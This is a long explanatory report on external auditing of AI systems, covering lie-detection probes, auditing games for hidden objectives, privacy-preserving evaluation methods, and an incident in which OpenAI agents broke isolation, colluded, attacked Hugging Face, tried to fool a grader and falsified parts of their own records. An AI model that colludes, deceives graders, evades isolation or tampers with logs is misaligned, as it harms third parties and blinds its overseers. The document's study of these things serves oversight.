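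The probes did much worse on kinds of lie they had not been trained on, such as a model denying that it knew the answer to a dangerous question. With full access and the most data, the average AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For lies in which a model under pressure chose a different answer from its usual one, the probes for two of the models scored 0.49 and 0.47, which is close to guessing. More data often made the probes worse, and so did more internal access for some kinds of lie. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had partly learned to recognise the effects of being told to lie, which are absent when a model lies for another reason. An auditor doesn't know in advance what kind of lie to look for, so 0.67 is probably a better guide than 0.99 to how well such a probe would work in practice.

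### How far the results generalise

The models in the first two tasks each had fewer than 1,000 parameters, so the largest probes were more than 200 times the size of the model they were auditing. An auditor of a commercial language model would not have that advantage. The third task used large models, but it tested only one audit question and took its lies from an existing benchmark. Some of the published charts also show whichever of the 64 runs did best on the test data. This makes the probes look more accurate than they would be in a real audit, where the auditor has no answer key for choosing the best run.

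The experiments also tested only one way of using each set of resources, and a better method might get more from the same access. They did not vary access to training data or documents. In the earlier cases, including Rotterdam's welfare model and the hospital risk score, that kind of access was often the most useful for explaining what evaluators found.

Goyal and colleagues conclude that access, data and computing power can sometimes substitute for one another, which gives auditors and companies something to negotiate over. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) had reached nearly the opposite view after reviewing earlier research. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, they wrote that different aspects of access "do not appear to be substitutable". Their example is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular input sets off. An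 evaluator limited to queries would find one very hard to detect, even with the full training data and a specification of the model.

The disagreement comes mostly from differences in the tasks. Each additional query makes an average over many ordinary cases more precise, but reveals a backdoor only if it happens to trigger one. Charnock and colleagues also count time as a separate resource, because evaluators need longer to use deeper access. Goyal and colleagues did not vary the time evaluators had.

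### Searching for a hidden objective

Probes test for one thing that the researcher has already defined, whereas in an auditing game human teams have to work out what is wrong with a model. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to pursue an objective and conceal it, then asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, including one with access to the model's parameters and training data. The team that could only query the model failed.

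This supports Casper and colleagues, but four teams is a very small sample. If one team was going to fail for an unrelated reason, such as less experience, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with the least access. The successful team had both the parameters and the training data, so its success doesn't show which helped. Taylor and colleagues later ran a game in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

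Human teams are expensive, and they can't repeat an investigation once they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore used an AI agent as the investigator. The researchers built 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to admit it. The agent questioned each model, then made ten guesses about the behaviour, and succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and set of tools.

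| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and the best black-box tools | 51.6% to 58.0% |
| Chat and a white-box tool meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The best black-box tools used a second AI model to write many varied prompts. They also needed features beyond a chat window, such as letting the investigator write the start of the model's reply or have the model continue a piece of plain text. An evaluator who can't see inside the model may therefore still gain a lot from a more flexible interface.

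White-box tools helped with some models. With ordinary chat, the agent noticed one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts. This rose to 8 with a tool that breaks the model's internal values into recognisable topics, and to 14 with one that describes those values in words. But it rose to 15 with two of the black-box tools. On the models with the strongest training against confessing, the agent did slightly worse with white-box tools than with chat alone.

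Often the agent had useful evidence but didn't use it, or followed a false lead. For instance, the honesty tool made models confess to faults they did not have. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a more capable one might have made better use of the internal data. Behaviours that researchers implant through brief training may also be easier to find than ones that develop by accident. These results therefore don't refute the case for white-box access, but they do show that access is of little use to an evaluator who can't interpret the data it provides.

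### What each side needs to keep secret

Developers resist deeper access mainly because it risks leaks. A leading model costs tens of millions of dollars or more to train, and a competitor who obtained its parameters could use it without paying for that training. Even limited information can be sensitive, because outsiders can work out parts of a model's design from its output probabilities.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators also have secrets, such as their test questions. They compare a developer that knows the questions in advance with Volkswagen, whose cars detected the official emissions test and fully ran their pollution controls only during it. An AI developer would not need to detect the test, because it usually knows when one is taking place and controls the system throughout.

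NIST protects its photographs by running developers' software on its own computers. Developers of large language models rarely give their models to anyone, so evaluators normally send their questions to the developer's computers, where the developer can record them. Some developers promise certain customers not to store their data, but an evaluator may have no way to check that they keep that promise.

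One objection to keeping evaluators' methods secret from the developer is that it makes evaluations worse. After an early outside evaluation of one of its models, Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluators find more if it had known their methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a developer can help just as well by telling the evaluator more about the model, and that independence is worth some duplicated work.

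### Ways to grant access without giving the model away

Several arrangements protect at least one side's secrets. They differ in what the evaluator can verify.

| Arrangement | What the evaluator can verify | What the evaluator has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Research interface: the developer's computers run the evaluator's analyses | Any result the interface allows, including from internal values | That this is the model in use, and that the developer isn't recording the tests |
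| Supervised remote access: the company approves the evaluator's code and runs it on its data | The result of each approved calculation | That the company ran the code on complete, unaltered data |
| Secure enclave: a sealed part of a processor runs the test | That the approved code ran on the files both sides loaded | The hardware, and that the loaded model is the one in use |
| Zero-knowledge proof: mathematical evidence that a hidden calculation was correct | That the result came from the model and data the developer registered | That the registered data are sound, and that the result holds for new cases |

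A research interface can provide what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access. Such an interface is hard to design because some combinations of internal values would let an evaluator reconstruct the parameters. A developer can instead invite evaluators to work on its premises, as nuclear sites host inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has more than 300. Casper and colleagues argue that confidentiality contracts and conflict-of-interest rules could make auditors no more likely to leak than a developer's own staff, whom competitors regularly try to recruit. But according to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model by January 2026.

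The non-profit OpenMined has built software for supervised remote access. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes how researchers used it to study the French video site Dailymotion. Dailymotion put data about its recommendations on a secure server and gave the researchers invented data of the same form to develop their code on. It then reviewed the code and let it run on the real data. The researchers never saw the records, but they learned that the site did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. Amsterdam had a similar arrangement with journalists, in which the city ran their tests and returned only the counts. In both cases, the outsiders depended on the organisation to supply the right data.

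### Secure enclaves

An enclave can protect both the evaluator's and the developer's secrets. The UK's AI Safety Institute and Anthropic tried one with OpenMined's help. The institute supplied biology questions, Anthropic supplied a model, and both approved the code for putting the questions to the model. The enclave then issued a certificate that it had run only that code. Anthropic did not see the questions. The institute could see the model's architecture, the plan of its layers, but not its parameters. The test took less than two hours.

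However, this was a rehearsal using public questions and GPT-2, a model that had been public since 2019. Beers and Toner thought that doing the same with the largest models would take significant engineering but no new fundamental research. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) also rates enclaves as the most promising way to keep the inputs to an evaluation private, but says nobody yet knew whether they could handle models with billions of parameters.

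Other methods keep the data encrypted throughout, or split the calculation among several parties so that none of them sees everything. These methods can be extremely slow. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) estimated that splitting the training of even a small eight-layer network among several parties, with protection against cheating, could require them to exchange up to 5 petabytes of data, at a cost of $450,000.

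### Cryptographic proof

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues developed an alternative called ZkAudit, which needs neither special hardware nor a trusted intermediary. The developer first publishes a commitment to its training data and model, a kind of digital fingerprint that reveals nothing about them but would no longer match if the developer changed them. The developer also publishes a proof that training on those data produced that model. An auditor then specifies a calculation, such as a comparison between groups. The developer runs it in private and publishes the answer with a second proof, which anyone can check in about ten milliseconds.

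Producing the proofs takes much longer. For a small image classifier, proving one training step on a single picture took up to 328 seconds. The full audits were still affordable. Checking whether a recommender had suppressed a particular film cost between $0.42 and $10.59, depending on the precision required, and an audit that involved training the recommender twice cost $8,456. The researchers put the cost of a demographic comparison at $108, but they used pictures of flowers, so they showed what such an audit would cost without comparing any demographic groups. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) reports that such proofs still require too much computation for language models with tens of billions of parameters.

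ZkAudit reveals the model's architecture and does not protect against a developer who manipulates the training data. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) showed in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that a cryptographic certificate may hold only for the test data used, so auditors need fresh data that are independent of the model. Bucknall and colleagues note that existing schemes of this kind let the developer see the whole audit, so the schemes protect only the developer's secrets.

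*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full proofs for occasional audits in which the parties want to rely on cryptography alone. It suggests proving only a sample of decisions when a system makes them constantly, and it recommends enclaves instead of proofs when everyone trusts the hardware.

None of these methods makes a company take part. In OpenMined's deployments up to early 2025, the company could refuse any question. Beers and Toner therefore argue that companies can no longer use privacy and trade secrets as conclusive reasons to refuse access, and that legislators should back important research that a company would rather decline.

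## Frontier language models: evaluation by agreement with the developer

Secure enclaves and cryptographic proofs can protect a company's secrets, but the company first has to agree to an evaluation. Evaluators of frontier models, the most capable language models, need the developer's agreement to get early access to a model, see internal records, spend time on site and, often, publish their findings. In August 2026 three outside researchers reported on an incident at OpenAI and described the terms of their work in unusual detail. A few weeks later Anthropic and OpenAI offered to let evaluators work inside their offices, which started a dispute over who would control the evaluators' reports.

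### Why language models are hard to score

A hospital can later compare a sepsis model's score with a diagnosis, but a language model gives advice, writes software and carries out long tasks, and most of this work has no single correct answer. Evaluators can choose tasks with a checkable result, such as an exam question or a program that has to run. For everything else they need people or other AI models to grade the output, and graders make mistakes too.

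The result also depends on how hard the evaluator tries. Principles shared by government testers and published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) distinguish a model's best performance from its performance in expected use. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 5% of attempts. An evaluator who tries once will probably see it fail, but 100 independent attempts give a 99% chance of at least one success. The best result from many attempts matters to a government worried about weapons, while a company buying a customer service chatbot is more concerned with how the model usually performs.

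Language models also change quickly. The Michigan test of Epic's sepsis model used records that were two to three years old, but hospitals were still using the model. Few companies sell a two-year-old language model as their main product.

A language model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Scheming evaluations place a model in an artificial situation to see whether it misbehaves when the situation suggests it won't be caught. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that UK AISI has criticised many of these tests for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions. A control condition would be the same situation without the feature that supposedly provokes the misconduct. Without one, an evaluator can't tell scheming from an ordinary mistake.

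In the incident at OpenAI, models reasoned about their evaluators outside an artificial test of that kind. The AI agents had read a published paper about their benchmark and concluded that a grader would check how they had reached their answers. They put great effort into fooling this check, which OpenAI had not set up.

### Testing before release

Government institutes and non-profits both test frontier models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testers, has ten members, including the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. It was founded in November 2024 as a network of "AI safety institutes" and has since refocused on the science of measurement. Its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) calls third-party evaluators crucial to trusted adoption of advanced AI.

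The best-documented non-profit is METR, which mainly tests how well AI systems can carry out long tasks without supervision. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, dated 26 June 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September. METR says it does this work partly to try out arrangements for third-party evaluation.

Access varies from one agreement to the next. In an exercise in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR their most capable internal models and a lot of unpublished information, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. To review one section of an Anthropic risk report, METR read five passages that Anthropic removed from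 the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Reading this material is outside-the-box access, which many evaluators in earlier cases lacked.

Developers can have little time to act on an external evaluation before release. According to Sato, a METR staff member, METR gave OpenAI an interim report on its evaluation of GPT-5 on 1 August 2025. OpenAI released the model on 7 August. If METR had found a serious problem, OpenAI would have had six days to fix it or postpone the launch.

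Developers can usually read an evaluator's test questions. In a 2026 pilot, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), founded by the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage, tested Google's Gemini on prompts that Google could not see, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The pilot used hardware that certifies which code it has run, and Google could hide approved parts of its own code. OpenMined's earlier trial of this approach had used only GPT-2. Google remained part of the chain of trust, so the evaluators still had to take some things on its word.

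Even a good test before release may not measure what later matters. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol appeared less than two weeks before copies of the model took part in the incident at OpenAI. A test of how capably one agent works alone doesn't show how hundreds of agents will behave when they can talk to each other.

### Measuring unequal performance

METR's tests cover autonomy and misconduct, not whether a chatbot serves some people worse than others. Earlier research rated developers' own reporting on unequal service as vague at best. Yet this is one of the easier things for an outsider to measure, because it requires only black-box access and questions with known answers.

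An evaluator can ask a chatbot the same question twice and change only what the user says about themselves, much as the journalists did with the Rotterdam welfare records. Suppose the chatbot answers 80% of questions correctly for one kind of user and 77% for another. With different questions for each user, the standard sample-size formula requires about 2,900 questions per group to detect the gap. Asking both users the same questions needs far fewer, because only the questions on which the results differ count towards the gap:

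n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (d − g²) / g²

Here g is the gap and d is the share of questions that the chatbot answers correctly for one user but not the other. If it gets 4% of questions right only for the first user and 1% right only for the second, g is 0.03 and d is 0.05, so about 430 questions are enough.

This method tests how the chatbot responds to a description of the user. Real users also differ in how they write and what they ask, so to measure the full disparity the evaluator would need a sample of real conversations, which the developer holds. A human expert also has to judge advice on legal or medical problems, which makes each case far more expensive to evaluate than an exam question.

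### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited outsiders to examine the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, did so and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

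On 29 July the two sides agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and had OpenAI intended them for public use?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What were the main events, and in what order?
4. How did the agents reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they try to conceal what they were doing?
6. Did they collaborate?
7. Did the nature of the tasks contribute to the misconduct?

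OpenAI asked for the last investigation and set the period it covered, 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI has said elsewhere that agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May, and that the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July. The investigation did not cover either of these facts, or OpenAI's safeguards, its own inquiry and its plans to prevent a repeat. The researchers could therefore describe what the agents did but not judge how well the company had controlled them.

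METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, because there was far too much material for three people to read. Most transcripts, which record an agent's actions and reasoning, were very long, and many ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process). The researchers relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise them.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation and accounted for about 5% of the agents. METR found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and that it made errors the researchers missed for some time. They could not rule out that it had misled them, though they saw no specific case of this. A model from another company would have avoided this conflict, but using one would presumably have meant sending OpenAI's secrets to a competitor.

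### How the gaps in the data came to light

The first visit was meant to be the only one. OpenAI initially gave the researchers about 80 transcripts and about 150,000 entries from the agents' main message board. When they asked for more, it provided about 200 further transcripts and, late on the last day, all 1.2 million entries. OpenAI had chosen the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. In the draft they submitted on 1 August, the researchers said they couldn't draw confident conclusions, partly because they didn't know how complete the data were.

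On 3 August they described the broader data they would need, but said they were willing to continue without it if the report stated this limitation. OpenAI chose that option because collecting everything would have taken much longer. It also invited them back to clarify how it had assembled the data.

During the second visit, on 5 and 6 August, the researchers estimated how much they were missing by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the researchers found the transcripts for only three of them. OpenAI later searched more carefully and found six. With a sample of only 15, finding three is compatible with a true share of findable transcripts anywhere from about 4% to 48%, but it was enough to show that the researchers were probably missing most of the relevant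 activity.

OpenAI then repeated the check on about 300 messages and traced 25% of them. Allowing for authors that the search had missed, it estimated the true share at roughly 30%. It collected a more complete set and invited the researchers back for 15 and 16 August. This time, it selected transcripts with a simple search for any agent that had used the main board. This search added most of the final total of about 1,300.

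The researchers sampled another 100 messages and concluded that their transcripts now covered the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the board. Many transcripts were missing short passages, so the researchers estimated that they could see a bit over 90% of the activity.

The extra data changed the findings. The researchers learned only on the third visit that some agents had succeeded in falsifying small parts of their own records, which METR estimates happened in about 7% of the transcripts. The researchers also corrected parts of their timeline. A report published after the second visit would have been based on less than a third of the activity.

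The sampling worked because the researchers could compare the transcripts with a separate record, the message board. They had no similar way to check OpenAI's statements that the transcripts were unredacted and that nothing critical had happened between 26 June and 6 July, when the earlier message board was wiped. They saw no evidence against either statement, but they could not inspect OpenAI's systems.

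### What a full investigation would need

The day before agreeing to these terms, METR published its view of how to investigate such an incident. It said an investigator should establish which models were involved, what safeguards were active, how the agents reasoned, and whether they deceived people or colluded. Other questions were whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, whether particular training caused the behaviour, and whether the developer's remedies would work. The Decoder reports that METR thought this could take weeks or months. The table compares the access METR listed as necessary with the access it had at OpenAI.

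| What a full investigation needs | What the researchers had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments in which the agents worked | About 1,300 transcripts, with some passages missing |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
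| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | Nothing, because training was outside the scope |
| Ideally, retraining without parts of the data to see what changes | Nothing |

OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the main model after the incident, so even its own researchers could not use it. This may well have been a sensible precaution, but it also prevented anyone outside OpenAI from testing whether the model would do the same again, which is one of the things a company considering a similar model would most want to know.

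### Redactions, and what readers learn about them

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the researchers' report. It sent back three rounds of redactions before publication, along with feedback that led the researchers to change some of the structure, emphasis and tone. Their private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of these quotations, and the researchers paraphrased some of the others.

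The report opens by stating that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. This is useful because the investigators know what was there and readers don't, but readers have to trust the investigators' judgement of what is important. Unlike ProPublica's COMPAS data, the transcripts are not public, so other researchers can't check them for mistakes.

METR's four-company exercise had looser terms. Any company could withdraw partway through for any reason, so a company with bad results could have disappeared from the study. Companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR told readers only if it considered the omission highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that some interesting supporting details were omitted without a specific note. However, the companies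 were sent the draft a week before publication to notify them, not to seek their approval.

During the OpenAI investigation, METR's researchers were aware that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident. They wrote that this had affected their decisions on drafting and redaction, though they stood by their substantive conclusions. No fee was involved, but an evaluator that needs a company's permission to work has a reason to stay on good terms with it, whether or not the company pays.

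### The offer to embed evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed letting outside evaluators work inside AI companies with an employee's level of access and publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days that assessors should have "editorial independence", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). OpenAI also plans to let outside groups test models during training, when a developer can still change them relatively easily.

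An embedded evaluator could watch a problem develop, ask for records before anyone has selected them, and talk to staff who have not prepared for an interview, none of which METR could do in six days. AI evaluators would work under a contract with the company, whereas nuclear inspectors work under a treaty.

Anthropic chose Faculty, the AI arm of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic will pay for the work itself but said that pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. In June it had proposed rules that would make leading developers hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them, and a system for rating and assigning evaluators so that companies could not pick a lenient one, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

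Outside experts responded with conditions of their own. The AI Evaluator Forum, whose members include METR and AVERI, published a letter on 18 September signed by dozens of people, among them the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. As The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) describes it, the letter asks for:

- the same access to systems, data, tools and workspaces as an internal assessor;
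- direct access to the company's board;
- freedom to publish, and protection from retaliation;
- several evaluators with different specialities in each company.

The forum's members may hope to do this work themselves, so they have an interest in the terms. But access to the board would help any evaluator whose findings the managers dislike. Having several evaluators would also make it harder for a company to dismiss a finding as one firm's view.

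### Negotiations over publication

Both companies offered evaluators less in private talks than they promised in public. Until at least 5 October, they wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, two people told Reuters. One of them said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed by 8 October.

*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decide on their own methods, findings and publications. But firms new to Anthropic need its approval for their reports until they are familiar with its models. OpenAI denied seeking approval over entire reports. It said that it usually cut confidential details, and that evaluators may say so when the cuts are large.

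Anthropic's distinction matters because the embedding plan brings in new firms. A right to approve a report goes well beyond a right to remove trade secrets, since it lets a company block a report that contains none. Evaluators new to the work probably make more mistakes, but a company can correct those by commenting on a draft, as companies did in METR's exercise.

### The case for company control

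The companies have strong reasons to be careful. An evaluator with an employee's access could learn how a company trains its models, which its rivals would pay a great deal to know. A leak could not be undone, and a confidentiality contract would give the company little protection, because it would be very hard to prove that a rival's next model used the leaked idea. For companies seeking stock market valuations of a trillion dollars, one leak could cost more than all the evaluations put together, and a small non-profit could never pay for the damage.

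Security is as serious a concern as money. Each extra person with access is another target for spies and criminals trying to steal a model, and a thief who got one could remove its safeguards. A detailed report could also help people attack a company's systems, or show future models how to escape monitoring. Some findings should therefore stay secret at least until the company has fixed the problem, as is normal with software flaws.

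Two safeguards discussed in the talks were to have company staff observe the embedded teams and to stop evaluators from working inside two companies at once. The restriction on evaluators would limit leaks, with the modest drawback that the same people could not compare companies directly. Observers could do more harm, since an employee may not want to describe a problem to an evaluator while a colleague is listening.

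These arguments justify removing particular facts, but not changing conclusions. But the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence about risk, as a person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters. In the Hugging Face investigation, for example, OpenAI removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. Those details might have helped explain the model's behavior. A neutral third party who could read the full text and rule on each cut would help in such cases, but neither company is reported to have offered one.

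### Selection and capture

Critics worry most about who picks the evaluator. A company that can choose will tend to avoid evaluators known for harsh reports, and the evaluators know this. New York City's auditors of hiring tools, whom employers choose and pay, are in a similar position. Evaluators in an AI company would depend even more on the company that picks them, because there are few others to work for.

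Capture can also happen through friendship and careers. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation, and an Anthropic employee recently left for METR. Critics have also pointed to evaluators' ties to effective altruism, a movement that has put much of its money and effort into AI risk. METR replies that it takes no funding from the leading AI companies and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended.

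AI companies and safety officials say that the field has always been small and that people who have built frontier models are well placed to test them. They have a point, since an evaluator without that experience might have accepted OpenAI's first 80 transcripts. But expertise does not make an evaluator independent, and public disclosure of personal ties would at least let readers judge that independence.

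Large contractors are the obvious alternative, and some already test AI systems for clients. They have fewer ties to the AI safety movement but more to lose commercially by offending a major technology company. Henry Papadatos, who heads the non-profit SaferAI, objects that the AI companies' efforts are "only based on their goodwill", which choosing a different firm would not change.

### Assurance levels

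The phrase "independently evaluated" can describe a few days of questions through a public interface or months with internal records. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI assurance levels to distinguish such evaluations. Higher levels require more access and less trust in the company's word. At the first level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and rely on the company for much of their evidence. At the fourth, they check continuously, using methods that should work even if the company is trying to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues suggest the first level as a starting point for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

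The Hugging Face investigation shows what moving up the scale would involve. It lasted six days and depended on OpenAI to collect the data, so it sits near the bottom. But the researchers checked the first set of transcripts for completeness against the message board, and found a gap that OpenAI had not reported. To rule out deliberate deception, they would also have needed to copy records directly from OpenAI's systems and to have some assurance that nobody had altered those records first.

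A level describes the strength of an audit, not whether the system passed, so it is informative only alongside the findings. A company could advertise a level 2 audit that found serious faults, just as New York employers can comply with the law by publishing a poor result.

### Whether government testers are independent

A government laboratory could avoid some of these problems because it doesn't need the companies' money and can handle classified information. NIST's face recognition programme is one example. The programme's counterpart for advanced AI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is in a much weaker position.

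CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, and has no permanent leader, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). In April the government dropped a new director within days. This was apparently Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher whom the Commerce Department rejected during the hiring process, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. The replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute is now also acting director of CAISI.

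The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Buyers can use NIST's published face recognition results, and rivals can challenge them. Unpublished tests might still help the government or persuade a company to fix a fault, but outsiders cannot tell whether they have.

According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), the administration was planning in October to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office.

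Critics fear that political staff could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the AI industry, which the president has asked to police itself under a voluntary pact. Others argue that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The Associated Press did not report that anyone had altered a finding, but with no reports coming out, outsiders would be unlikely to notice if someone had.

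## Laws that require audits or open data to researchers

A frontier developer can refuse evaluators access or set its own terms for it. Legislators in Europe and the United States have begun to limit that freedom. New York City's hiring law was an early attempt, but it covers only hiring algorithms used in the city. The European Union (EU) requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms, and Illinois will require audits of the largest AI developers from 2028. Most of these audits check whether a company has followed legal rules or its own safety plan. Very few would measure how often a system is wrong or which groups of people its errors affect.

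### Yearly audits of online platforms

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the Act in areas such as content moderation, advertising and the protection of children.

One of those duties is to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination. The platform writes its own risk assessment, but Article 35 requires its countermeasures to be reasonable, proportionate and effective. An auditor can therefore criticise a plan even if the platform has followed it exactly.

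The company must give auditors access to all relevant data and premises, and answer their questions. It chooses the auditor, but the auditor cannot have sold it related services in the previous year, cannot sell it any in the following year, and cannot accept a fee that depends on the result. The company must change auditors after ten consecutive years.

Each audit ends in an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. The company has a month to explain how it will act on the recommendations, or why it won't. It must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it. It may cut confidential passages from the public version, but regulators get the full text.

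The first audit reports appeared in late 2024, most of them by large accounting firms. These firms mainly have experience checking procedures and internal controls, which suits many of the Act's duties but is less useful for finding out how a recommendation algorithm affects its users.

The DSA requires the largest platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy of their automated content moderation for each official EU language, and auditors check whether they have complied. A gap between languages is a form of unequal performance, but the figures depend heavily on how the platform finds its mistakes. Suppose one removal in ten is wrong in both German and Maltese, and the platform counts only the mistakes that users appeal. If users appeal half of the wrong removals in German and a tenth of those in Maltese, the published error rates will be 5% and 1%.

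### How researchers apply for a platform's data

Article 40 lets outsiders study the same companies without working for them. The procedure for internal data opened on 29 October 2025:

1. A researcher applies to a national regulator, describing the data, the reason for needing them, the security arrangements and the project's funding.
2. The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides whether the researcher qualifies. For many of the largest platforms, that country is Ireland.
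3. If so, the regulator sends the platform a formal request.
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for a change. It can argue only that it does not have the data, or that giving access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must then suggest an alternative.
5. The regulator decides on the objection within another 15 days.

Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and promise to publish their results free of charge. Most journalists would not qualify on their own, so a newsroom like ProPublica would need an academic partner. The research must also concern systemic risks in the EU or what the platform has done about them.

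The data can include what individual users saw, records of moderation decisions and the results of a company's experiments on new features. Outsiders lacked this kind of material in earlier cases. A researcher could, for example, ask for posts in two languages, have native speakers judge them again, and calculate error rates without relying on the platform's own count. Wrong removals would be fairly easy to measure, but violations the platform missed would be harder, because if one in 200 of the posts left online breaks the rules, a random sample of 2,000 contains only about ten violations.

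It is too early to judge the procedure by its published results. A study that began on the first day would have had about thirteen months by December 2026, including the time spent on the application.

### The decision against X

Article 40 also gives researchers, including those at non-profits, access to data that is already public on a platform, such as posts and the number of people who have viewed them. Researchers apply directly to the company rather than through a regulator. Enforcement has so far concentrated on this simpler right.

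On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, in its first decision that a company had breached the Digital Services Act. The Commission found that X had obstructed researchers, used misleading blue ticks and kept an inadequate archive of advertisements. X's terms of service barred eligible researchers from collecting public data themselves, for instance with automated tools, and its application process created unnecessary obstacles for them. X has challenged the decision in the EU's General Court.

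The Commission opened its case against X in December 2023 and took two years to decide it. The decision came eighteen months too late for any researcher who wanted to study X during the European elections of June 2024. In October 2025 the Commission also provisionally found that Meta and TikTok had made it too difficult for researchers to get public data.

The DSA allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. This gives the regulator more leverage than any outside evaluator has had in the cases described so far, but a fine does not produce the missing study.

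### What the EU AI Act asks of outside evaluators

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them for systemic risks, including by trying to provoke failures, but it does not require outsiders to do the testing. The European Commission has been able to enforce this requirement since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model through an interface or to its source code.

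A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, goes further. Companies can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Signatories agree to have qualified external evaluators test a model for systemic risk, in addition to testing it themselves. They can skip the external tests if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and failed to find anyone qualified. If they found no one, they have to allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

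Signatories also agree that, after a model's release, they will give some independent evaluators free access to its most capable version, its written reasoning, and a version with few safeguards. But they have to publish only summaries of their safety documents, and only where this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

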